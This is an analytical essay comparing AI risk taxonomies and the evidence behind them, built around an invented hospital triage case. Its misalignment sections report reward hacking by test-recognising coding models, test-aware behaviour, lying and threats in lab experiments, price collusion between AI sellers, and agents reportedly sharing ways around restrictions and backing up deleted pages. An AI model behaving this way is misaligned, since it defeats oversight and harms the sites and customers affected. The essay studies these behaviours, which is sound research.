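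Kasirzadeh's scenario needs a final shock, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift that might never produce a recognisable disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that gradual loss of control has no single agent behind it and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the work of managing the risk would have to happen after the AI leaves the developer, and would concern how society adopts it and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

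### Whether people would reverse course

An obvious objection is that people would notice and stop. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that would hold it back, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people have repeatedly fought over new technologies and changed how those technologies developed.

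This criticism of the scenarios as forecasts is fair, but it slightly overstates what they leave out. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that states could use AI to prevent protests. Citizens in Kasirzadeh's account do resist surveillance, though governments respond with more of it. The objection is strongest early on, while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. If people wait until the loss of influence is obvious, they may have fewer ways to resist.

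Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the transition safe, either. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

### AI as normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, offers a fuller reason for optimism. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and organisations stayed in charge. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. On this view, institutions will have time to adapt to AI too. The essay notes that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours. Those figures predate the spread of AI agents, so they are a poor guide to how fast people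 are adopting AI now.

The essay accepts that having a person approve every decision usually fails, because either the person starts approving decisions without scrutiny or a less careful competitor wins. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same thing. But the essay argues there are many other ways to keep control, including audits, continuous monitoring, strict limits on what a system can access, and automatic shut-offs. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new rules that halt trading when prices move too sharply, which did not require them to review each trade.

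The essay also predicts that market forces will help, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. This argument is reasonable for unreliable AI but weaker for gradual disempowerment, in which companies hand over decisions because the AI is good at them.

The disagreement is largely about whether human work will remain valuable. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that as AI takes over existing tasks, people will move to new ones, and more and more jobs will consist of directing and supervising AI systems. If that is right, companies and governments will still need people, and the third step of the disempowerment argument fails. If AI becomes better at supervising too, the prediction looks much weaker. The essay excludes military AI, so it doesn't address the argument about soldiers who refuse orders. *A guide to understanding AI as normal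 technology*, a later clarification, concedes that the essay should have said more clearly that societies need resilience against diffuse risks as well as catastrophes.

### Delegation to human experts

People already hand over important decisions to doctors, lawyers and accountants whose reasoning they can't follow, and they have given up many skills to machines without much regret. Being slow at long division harms hardly anyone. Relying on AI in the same way often does individuals no harm either. Losing a skill is a harm only if the person still needs it, as a doctor does when the software is wrong or unavailable, or needs it to learn something else. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which a calculator can handle but which children need to understand before they can learn algebra.

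The comparison with experts is less reassuring for whole societies. A doctor is also a patient, a taxpayer and a voter, and can refuse to do something monstrous. When citizens delegate to officials, power moves to other people who have to live under the same government. Replacing the officials with AI would remove that connection between decision-makers and citizens, even if the AI gave better advice.

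### The problem of measurement

Bengio and colleagues call it "highly speculative" that losses of individual autonomy could add up to damage across society, and say that researchers lack methods to detect this. Their writing group included Kasirzadeh and two of Kulveit's co-authors, so at least some of its members were familiar with the argument.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains part of why AI's effect on learning is hard to measure. Controlled experiments can show whether people learn, but only for a few hundred people at a time. Records of AI use cover millions of people, but show only the work they produce with it. A country could therefore become more productive while its next generation of workers learned less, and neither kind of evidence would reveal it.

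Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much popular culture people still create. These would help, but a high AI share could also mean that people were delegating sensibly. Tracking how often people overrule an AI's recommendation, and whether anything changes when they do, would be more informative.

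## AI systems with aims of their own, and AI systems that might be harmed

People who rely too much on an AI system still treat it as a tool, as do critics who write about bias, error and misuse. A tool can work better for some people than for others, it can break, and someone can use it to hurt people. But a tool has no aims, and nothing can be good or bad for it. Researchers who study misalignment or groups of interacting AI systems question whether AI is still a tool in this sense. Those who study AI welfare ask whether an AI system could itself be harmed.

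### How training can reward the wrong behaviour

Developers can't write down everything they want from a model, so they train it to do well on something they can measure. Suppose a company rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests. Honest attempts pass 60% of the time, while programs that recognise the tests and return the expected answers pass 95% of the time. If the model finds this trick during training, the trick will earn more reward than honest work and become more common. The company will then have trained the model to do something it never wanted, without any malfunction in the training process.

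*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting gaps in the measurement rather than by achieving the intended result. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats it as one form of misalignment, in which a system works exactly as programmed but pursues a goal that conflicts with what people wanted.

The reward often comes from a second model, which scores answers in place of a human judge and can score bad answers too highly. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight such scorers on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. On average, each scorer rated the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. One scorer rated the good answer higher in only 21% of the pairs that tested "hedge stripping", which means removing expressions of doubt from an answer. A chatbot trained with that scorer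 would presumably learn to sound more certain than it should.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models exploited shortcuts in tasks that involved using software tools. The rate was 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without the same reward-based training. The difference fits the idea that reward-based training encourages cheating, but it comes from only one family of models. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of the tasks and never exploited a shortcut, so capable models don't always cheat when they have the chance.

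### Mistakes and misalignment

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew. In their example of a mistake, an AI agent that runs a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut. It would be misalignment if the agent overloaded the line knowing that it would burn out and that the developer didn't want this.

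"Know" has a very broad meaning here. It covers a bias that works like an instinct, and a model that training has led to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good. A misaligned system therefore needn't be conscious or malicious, or even hide what it does. This broad meaning can make misalignment hard to identify in practice, because an outsider who sees only the power cut can't tell what the agent knew.

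Mistakes and misalignment call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues list better AI as one of the main remedies for mistakes, since a more capable agent would be more likely to notice the worn-out power line. But a more capable agent with the wrong aim may pursue that aim more effectively. Ordinary testing is also less reliable at detecting misalignment, because an agent that can recognise a test might behave well until the test is over. An agent that doesn't understand power lines will probably fail in a test much as it would in use.

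Bengio and colleagues nevertheless put loss of control under "malfunctions", next to unreliable output. This is defensible if a malfunction means any departure from what the developer wanted, but the word can also suggest a system that is bad at its job. That would be misleading, because the coding model that returned the expected answers was very good at what its training rewarded.

### Evidence from tests and from public websites

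Much of the most alarming evidence comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cited Anthropic's experiments in which models lied and made threats in pursuit of a goal. A sceptic can fairly reply that a model in an invented scenario may be continuing a familiar kind of story, and might never behave that way in real use.

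Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and exploit loopholes in the tests. This partly supports the sceptic, because a model that recognises a scenario as fictional may behave worse than it would in real use. But it could equally behave better, so a good test result is no more trustworthy than a bad one.

Evidence also came from outside the laboratory in 2026. According to a Reuters investigation summarised in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers, beginning in May. The agents, which researchers linked to OpenAI, used the wiki to exchange ways of completing technical tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator began to delete the pages, the agents made backups. OpenAI disputed that this was a hacking attempt.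 In a separate incident in July, OpenAI's agents breached the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites and published the results in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). It found edits that it believed came from OpenAI's agents, almost all in test areas that ordinary readers don't see. Agents had also tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool. They had sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had coordinated on its sites or compromised its data.

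These incidents weaken the objection that misalignment appears only in contrived tests, but they don't show that the agents wanted anything for themselves. *Worse Together* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, says that the agents in the German wiki and Hugging Face incidents shared the goal of solving a security task. By that account, they were using unapproved methods to do a task someone had given them.

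Some of the experts in the survey doubted that AI has goals at all. One said that harm comes from "human values imprinted into the model". Another replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while working through a checklist it wrote for itself, and saw no need for the agent to have goals in the human sense. This is a sensible use of the word "goal", but the example is weaker evidence of misalignment than it looks, because Shah and colleagues would call the deletion a mistake if the agent didn't know it would do damage.

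### AI sellers that keep prices high

Another of the experts expected the next five years to bring many narrow systems, each optimising something like profit or user engagement, rather than one superintelligence. Such systems may be "individually safe but collectively dangerous", as Slattery and colleagues put it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a group of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may get into conflicts that leave everyone worse off than necessary, and agents that ought to compete may collude.

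Sellers can collude without an agreement. Suppose two shops each sell 10 − 2p + q units a day, where p is the shop's own price and q is its rival's, and each unit costs 1 to supply. If each shop chooses its best price given the other's, both charge 4 and earn 18 a day. If both charge 5, each earns 20. A shop that cuts its price to 4 while its rival stays at 5 earns 21, but the rival then cuts its price too and both go back to earning 18. The shop that undercuts gains 1 on the first day and loses 2 every day afterwards. Two shops that care enough about future profits can therefore keep the price at 5 without communicating.

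Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a model of this kind to predict how AI sellers would behave, then tested the predictions with agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. Each agent set a price in every round and saw its own sales and profit, but not the formula that produced them. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to look when maximising profit.

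| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

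The patient pairs described their prices as a way to avoid a destructive price war. This behavior doesn't fit easily under bias, error or misuse. The agents were good at making money, and a shop owner who asks software to make money isn't misusing it. Fixing one agent wouldn't have been enough either, since prices were still 10% too high when a short-sighted seller replaced one of the patient ones.

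The table also gives some reassurance, because real competitors differ in their data, their software and how far ahead they plan, and most of those differences lowered prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the outcome also depends on how a company sets up its agent. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and only occasionally revised their pricing plan moved towards competitive prices when they played each other. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

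Both experiments used simulated markets, but Hammond and colleagues cite a study of a real one. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and the study found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. Keppo and colleagues note that margins rose only where every local competitor had adopted an algorithm. Those programs were much simpler than language models, so sellers evidently don't need advanced AI to stop competing.

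### Other failures between systems

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination by training one model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which in their experiment required pulling over to the left. Each rule is good on its own, but when simulations paired the two models, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

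A cascading failure can start with something smaller. In another of their experiments, GPT-3.5 rewrote news articles eight times in different styles and answered factual questions about each version. It got about 96% right at first and under 60% after the eighth rewrite. An editor who compared each version only with the previous one might have found little wrong.

As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI agents ran eight countries. All five language models tested showed some form of escalation, even from neutral starting conditions. The result is weak evidence of how likely a real war is, because governments wouldn't necessarily give a model that authority.

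Better AI should solve many coordination problems, since agents that communicate well can agree on, for example, which side of the road to pull over to. Hammond and colleagues warn that better AI may make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the result people want. A more capable pricing agent might find the profitable high price sooner.

Even agents that share a goal and have had ethical training can act less ethically together than alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with teams on consultancy and software tasks. On average, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics, and human raters also found their proposals less ethical. Single agents refused harmful requests more often, but refusals explained only part of the gap. In a team, one agent made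 a proposal and others with different specialisms revised it, and the revisions tended to make it more effective but less ethical.

This experiment and several like it show that a company can't assume a team of agents is safe just because it has tested each one alone. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which discusses these experiments, points out that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so it would be too strong to say that well-behaved agents had produced a badly behaved team.

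### Whether "rogue" agents excuse their makers

A company whose software damages someone else's website might prefer people to talk about rogue agents rather than about the company. Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann, used the word "rogue" but said that OpenAI must take responsibility for monitoring and preventing such behaviour. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) quotes her complaint that the burden "is falling onto everyone else, including smaller organizations". Cybernews' *Wikimedia uncovers unauthorized activity by OpenAI’s AI agents across its platforms* reports that OpenAI said it appreciated the findings and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity.

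The worry about language is justified, but it isn't a good argument against the idea of misalignment. A dog has aims of its own, and people still hold the owner responsible when it bites someone. Similarly, the developer of a misaligned agent chose what to reward in training, what the agent could access and when to let it run. The surveyed experts took misalignment seriously and still rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for nearly every risk.

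Responsibility is harder to assign when the harm comes from several companies' agents. If two shops' pricing agents settle on a high price, each owner can truthfully say its agent never made an agreement. The survey's organisers give the example of companies that supply computing power and data. Whether these companies should be held responsible for multi-agent risks depends on how much blame a distant cause deserves, which more evidence wouldn't settle.

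### Could anything be bad for an AI system?

If harm is a setback to someone's interests, an AI system can be harmed only if it has interests. The usual reason for thinking it might have them is that it might be sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. The question is older than today's chatbots. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) cites a 2015 defence of AI rights by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, as well as a news report that Anthropic had hired an AI welfare researcher.

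The case for including AI systems among the possible victims depends largely on scale. Once a company has trained a model, it can run millions of copies. Grey and Segerie describe futures in which enormous numbers of artificial minds do computational work in terrible conditions, or suffer inside simulations whose creators never meant to make anything sentient. They acknowledge that this may sound like science fiction.

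One of the surveyed experts put the chance of developing systems that can suffer at one in a million, but thought the suffering could be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming. If it were ten million times worse, the expected harm would be ten times that of factory farming. But nobody knows either number, and one could use the same arithmetic to justify almost any precaution against a sufficiently terrible possibility.

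Sceptics also have a good explanation for why chatbots seem to have feelings. People judge whether others are conscious partly by their language and their reactions to pain, and a model trained on human writing can imitate both. One expert who had published on the subject thought this imitation far more likely than real consciousness, and worried that people who believed a chatbot was conscious might trust bad advice, grow attached to software, or treat an AI as able to take the blame for its own actions. The ability to imitate feelings is a reason to distrust a chatbot's account of its own, but it doesn't show that no AI could have any.

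Protecting AI systems from harm could also conflict with safety, because shutdown might harm the system that people most need to shut down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people would keep an absolute right to protection from AI, even if some AI systems counted as persons. It describes the first challenge as finding criteria to distinguish such persons from mere tools, and nobody has found criteria that most researchers accept.

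### A severity scale with no place for the victim

The survey of experts included AI welfare among 24 risks, but the severity scale made AI welfare almost impossible to rate. The scale had ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, and none covered harm to an AI system. The instructions were to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate".

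It is hard to see how anyone could do this consistently. In that column, a harm counted as severe if it affected hundreds of thousands to millions of people. An expert would have had to decide whether a million copies of one model counted as one victim or a million, and whether deleting a copy was more like a death or like closing a program.

The questions about who was vulnerable had the same problem, because every option was a human role or an institution. One expert rated only the developers as vulnerable, reasoning that they would be responsible for creating a conscious being. Others disagreed about whether they were rating harm to AI systems or to people who wrongly believed in AI suffering. The organisers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it was unimportant.

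They added that the survey probably undercounted harm to animals for the same reason. The scale mentioned species only under environmental damage, so an animal could count as part of an ecosystem but not as a victim. Software that let a farm keep more chickens in the same shed might do no damage on any of the ten measures. Leaving out animals is harder to defend than leaving out AI, because few people doubt that a chicken can suffer.

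## Alternative taxonomies and how they sort the same harm

The experts in that survey had nowhere to record harm to an AI system, because the organisers had fixed the list of harms beforehand. Every taxonomy limits its users in a similar way, and the label someone gives a harm also affects which remedy they think of. Applying the main taxonomies to one invented case makes them easier to compare.

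A hospital that is short of money buys a cheap program to help its emergency nurses decide which patients a doctor should see first. The program is less accurate for patients aged 80 or over, because its developer trained it on records that included few of them. At first the nurses check every rating. After a few months they mostly stop, because the program is usually right and they have too many patients.

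Suppose 10,000 patients a year need urgent care, of whom 8,000 are under 80 and 2,000 are 80 or older. The program wrongly rates 5% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones as able to wait, or 400 people in each group. The nurses now check one rating in ten and catch 90% of the mistakes among those they check. The table shows how many urgent patients the hospital would overlook each year after different changes.

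| Change | Overlooked, under 80 | Overlooked, 80 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 364 | 728 |
| The program becomes as accurate for older patients as for younger ones | 364 | 91 | 455 |
| Nurses check every rating again | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Both | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Restoring the checks prevents far more harm than making the program equally accurate for both age groups. But it still leaves the hospital four times as likely to overlook an urgent patient aged 80 or over as a younger one, so someone concerned with fairness could reasonably object to stopping there. Different numbers would change the comparison. The hospital may not be able to afford the extra checks, and neither change addresses the budget that led it to buy the program.

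### Sorting by who is hurt and how

In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published a taxonomy of the risks of language models. Slattery and colleagues list its six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction
- environmental and socioeconomic harm

Most of these categories are kinds of harm, but "malicious uses" is a kind of cause. A false medical claim is classed as misinformation if a chatbot invents it and as malicious use if someone deliberately uses a chatbot to spread it, although a patient who believes it suffers the same harm either way.

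Shelby and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, focus more on the effects on people. Their terms describe the harm to the hospital's older patients well. The program serves these patients worse, which is a quality-of-service harm, and those who wait too long also lose medical care, which is an allocative harm.

Slattery and colleagues code both lists as including unequal performance between groups and overreliance on AI, so someone working from either list would probably notice the hospital's two immediate problems. They might ask for separate accuracy figures by age before the hospital buys anything, and for a design that keeps the nurses involved. They would have less reason to ask why there were so few nurses. The socioeconomic risks in Weidinger's list are mostly effects of AI, such as inequality and lost work, whereas the hospital was short of money before it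 bought the program.

### Sorting by cause

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted dangerous AI systems by what made them dangerous and whether this happened before or after their release. The two stages and four causes make eight pathways. These are some of Yampolskiy's examples:

| Cause | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer, or even a janitor, sabotages the software | A hacker reverses the goal of a system meant to cure cancer, so that it tries to cause more |
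| By mistake | The designers leave a bug or choose the wrong goal | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | People extract a complete AI from an alien radio signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that made the system friendly |
| Independently | A system that improves itself starts to pursue its own goals | A superhuman system pretends to be harmless until it can take over |

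The pathways differ greatly in likelihood, and Yampolskiy acknowledged that the cosmic ray pathway is unlikely. He thought the deliberate pathways deserved the most attention, because someone who sets out to build a malevolent AI can include every other kind of fault in it.

In a grid of ways an AI system becomes dangerous, the triage program's poor accuracy for older patients is a mistake before release, and the obvious remedy is better testing by the developer. The grid has no clear category for what the nurses did, because the program itself didn't change when they stopped checking it. The budget doesn't fit any category either.

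People now often describe AI risks by entity, intent and timing. These three labels are not Yampolskiy's own. Slattery and colleagues developed them from the grid by trying it on risks from other people's frameworks and changing it over three rounds until it fitted:

- Entity is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk by a decision or action.
- Intent is whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
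- Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, which they took to mean use by the public rather than only by developers.

Each label also has an "other" option, which makes 27 possible combinations. This is useful for the nurses because "other" under entity includes risks that arise from people and AI interacting.

Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, without looking for a deeper cause, so the entity label depends heavily on wording. "The program underrates older patients" attributes the fault to the AI system, while "the developer used too few records of older patients" attributes the same fault to a human decision. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could respond to human-caused risks with training requirements and to AI-caused ones with technical standards, so a writer's choice of subject could affect which response a regulator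 considers.

### Sorting by the source of danger

Other taxonomies group risks by the source of the danger, such as a criminal, a careless organisation or the AI itself. Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety published a well-known one in 2023. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists its four categories as malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs.

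The hospital's problem fits best under organisational risks. This category draws attention to the managers who chose the program, and to whether a worried nurse could have reported a problem to someone with the power to act. If the developer had rushed the program out to beat a rival, part of the problem would belong under the AI race. Slattery and colleagues found neither unequal performance nor overreliance in this taxonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues were writing about catastrophes, which are very different from a problem with a single hospital's queue.

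Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They chose these areas because each calls for a different kind of response. They say the result is "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and leave some risks out. In one of their examples, a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself. This is both misuse and misalignment, and they recommend using the remedies for both.

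Shah and colleagues give biased loan decisions as an example of misalignment, which suggests that the program's errors about older patients also belong in that category, though it would be natural to call them mistakes. They classify a harm by whether its cause lies in the system and its training or in surroundings the system had no information about. For example, an AI that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

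By this test, the hospital's program is misaligned when it underrates older patients because of its training records. It makes a mistake when it underrates a patient because an unrecorded painkiller hid a fever. A nurse would see the same wrong rating in both cases.

For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose better supervision during training, then monitoring the system as a security team would monitor an untrusted employee. For mistakes, they propose making the AI more capable, releasing it in stages, adding automatic checks on its actions, and keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes. Releasing the program in stages would probably have helped the hospital in both cases. Calling a biased program "misaligned" could confuse hospital staff, who might reasonably think the program had plans of its own.

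The nurses' behaviour doesn't fit any of the four areas, because "mistakes" covers only the AI's mistakes. It isn't clearly structural either, since changing the nurses' checks alone would have prevented most of the harm. If many hospitals cut their checks because of the same financial pressure, the structural label would fit better.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This taxonomy does cover the nurses, because its systemic risks include risks to human autonomy, such as the tendency to trust a machine too much. The report mentions several remedies from work on older kinds of automation, such as holding people more accountable for their decisions or varying their tasks so that they stay alert. Research also shows that people's first experiences with a system strongly affect how they use it later,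 so the hospital could let new nurses practise on cases where the program is wrong.

The program's unequal accuracy is harder to find in the report. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition left them out to focus on new risks from the most capable AI. Bengio and colleagues did this partly to avoid repeating the work of other bodies, including a United Nations panel, so the omission doesn't mean they think bias is unimportant. The report also covers only general-purpose AI, so if the hospital's program can only rate patients, the report doesn't cover any part of the case.

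"Systemic risk" has a second meaning, so two officials could agree to spend more on it while having entirely different projects in mind. In the EU's AI Act, it refers to large-scale harm that general-purpose models could cause. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the code of practice for such models names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues instead classify AI-assisted biological weapons as malicious use, and they count job loss as a systemic risk, though it is not among the EU's four.

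### Using several labels at once

The hospital's managers might want to know who should answer for the harm. A 2023 taxonomy by Critch and Russell addresses this more directly because it sorts risks by accountability. Its six types include diffusion of responsibility, wilful indifference, and effects that turn out worse than expected. The same number of overlooked patients could fall under either of the first two. The case is wilful indifference if the managers knew that the program was unreliable for older patients, and diffusion of responsibility if the developer, the managers and the nurses each assumed that somebody else was checking.

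*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* avoids choosing a single category. Instead, it describes each risk on seven dimensions and attaches remedies to most of the possible answers. The dimensions are:

- Intent: did someone mean to cause the harm?
- Competency: did the AI succeed at something harmful or fail at something useful?
- Entity: did the risk come from people, from AI or from both?
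- Polarity: was there one agent or several?
- Linearity: did the harm follow a simple chain of causes, or did it involve feedback and cascades?
- Reach: did it affect people outside the activity?
- Order: was it a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect?

The harm in the hospital's case is unintentional, so the recommended response is to strengthen accountability and investigate the causes of incidents. The case also involves both people and AI, so another recommendation is to improve the rules on how they work together. Some of the other advice is too general to be much use, such as creating trustworthy AI to address a failure of competence.

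This approach loses less information than a single label, but it allows 192 combinations, which is impractical for counting incidents because most combinations would have hardly any. The labels can also be surprising. The paper classes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", which it defines as mostly limited to those directly involved, but most people would say that the victims of a biological weapon had no part in the activity.

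Overlap between taxonomies matters more when people are counting harms than when they are looking for remedies. A researcher who counts the same incident in two categories has to remember that the percentages no longer add up to 100. But if a hospital treats its problem as both unequal accuracy and overreliance, it will fix more of it.

### How the MIT repository combined 74 frameworks

The AI Risk Repository is an attempt to combine all these lists. In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues began by searching a large academic database and seven collections of unreviewed papers. References, citations and suggestions from experts brought the total to 17,288 documents.

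The researchers read only some of these titles and abstracts. Software ranked the documents by likely relevance, based on the researchers' earlier choices, and they stopped once they had screened a large enough share and had found 50 irrelevant documents in a row. As a check, they had picked four important papers that the search should find. The software ranked one of these several thousand places down the list, but a different ranking model placed it among the first two documents. The method was good but imperfect, so the team may have missed some lesser-known frameworks.

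The team kept 43 documents: 21 from the database search, 13 from following references and citations, and 9 from experts. Later recommendations added another 31. More than half of the final 74 therefore came from suggestions, so the collection partly reflects whom the team knew or heard from. All 74 are in English.

Five researchers then copied out every category and subcategory of risk, keeping the original wording where they could. This produced the 1,725 entries. One researcher coded each entry and discussed difficult ones with the rest of the team. About 86% of the entries had enough detail to be labelled by entity, intent and timing, and 87% by domain.

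To create the domains, the team started with the six areas of Weidinger and colleagues, tried to sort the entries into them, and revised the areas when entries did not fit. The most common misfits were about unsafe or unreliable systems, attacks on AI systems, competition between developers, and weak governance. Only the seventh domain, AI system safety, failures and limitations, has no counterpart among the original six areas. This helps to explain why it includes problems as different as a robot that fails in bad weather, a model that deceives its developers, and an AI that might be suffering.

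Because of its starting point, the repository also has separate domains for malicious actors and for misinformation, as Weidinger and colleagues do, so its list of harms still includes a cause, malicious actors. The team says that a risk can belong to several domains, but it coded each entry only under the most relevant one. An entry describing the whole hospital case would be counted under either unequal performance or overreliance, but not both.

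### What the frameworks cover

The table shows how often each domain appears in the frameworks, and its share of the individual risks.

| Domain | Frameworks that mention it | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | 26% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | 19% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | 16% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 14% |
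| Privacy and security | 67% | 13% |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | 7% |
| Misinformation | 47% | 5% |

Most frameworks look fairly broad at this level but much narrower when compared with the 24 subdomains. On average, a framework covers 8 of them. The most thorough covers 20, and two cover only one each. Multi-agent risks appear in 7% of frameworks and AI welfare in 3% (two documents).

Five subdomains appear in more than half of the frameworks:

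- unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%)
- cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%)
- loss of privacy (56%)
- AI systems that lack ability or robustness (56%)
- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%)

Apart from privacy, these are all forms of bias, error or misuse. This is some of the best evidence that the three categories are a common core, at least among people who write taxonomies. But they make up only about 43% of the individual risks, if all of discrimination and toxicity counts as bias, misinformation and unreliable systems count as error, and malicious actors count as misuse. Most of the overlap between frameworks is in bias, error and misuse, and they differ in which other risks they include.

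The results are similar when risks are sorted by cause. The most common combination, at 18% of coded risks, is a human acting intentionally after an AI system's release, which resembles misuse. The next, at 14%, is an AI system doing something unintended after release, which resembles error. Together they make up about a third of the total. The resemblance is loose, because the first combination would also include an employer who deliberately replaces staff with AI.

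The frameworks would help the hospital less than the domain figures suggest. Overreliance appears in 33% of them and unequal performance in only 16%. By Slattery and colleagues' coding, just 7 of the 74 include both, and Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of those. The budget doesn't fit well even in the repository's own list. The competition subdomain covers AI developers and states racing each other, and the governance subdomain covers weak regulation.

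### Why the percentages do not rank the risks

A risk that appears in many frameworks isn't necessarily likely or serious. Slattery and colleagues say they could not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how it interacts with others. In the hospital, the program's inaccuracy is harmful mostly because nobody checks for it, but the repository would list inaccuracy and overreliance as separate entries and would not show that they are worse together.

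The percentages also depend on how the team chose and counted documents. Three versions of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy count as three frameworks, so a risk that appears in all three is counted three times. The share of risks also depends on how finely each framework divides its subject. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives approximate totals for each version, which work out to about 18 risks per framework for the first 43 and about 67 for nine added in April 2025. A few detailed documents can therefore change a domain's share of the risks considerably.

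The low figures for AI welfare and multi-agent risks show mainly that people who write general lists tend to leave these subjects out, and are much weaker evidence about how many researchers study them. The team wanted broad frameworks, so it excluded documents that dealt with only one category of risk. A long report entirely about AI welfare would normally not count. The exclusion was not strict, since the 74 documents include Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks, which covers only that one subdomain.

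Sorting risks by timing has a similar problem. Frameworks place 62% of risks after release and 13% before it, with the rest unclear or spread across both. Slattery and colleagues worry that this may draw attention away from dangers during development. They may be right, but the division can be arbitrary. In the hospital case, the developer chose the training records before release, and the harm to patients came afterwards. Developers also keep retraining and updating systems already in use, so there may be no clear line between the two stages.

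### Who uses the taxonomies

Citation counts give a rough idea of influence. In November 2025, Google Scholar listed 1,106 citations for the 2021 version of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, 225 for Hendrycks and colleagues, 194 for Shelby and colleagues, and 138 for Yampolskiy. But a citation may be only a passing mention, and it doesn't show that anyone used the categories to sort real cases.

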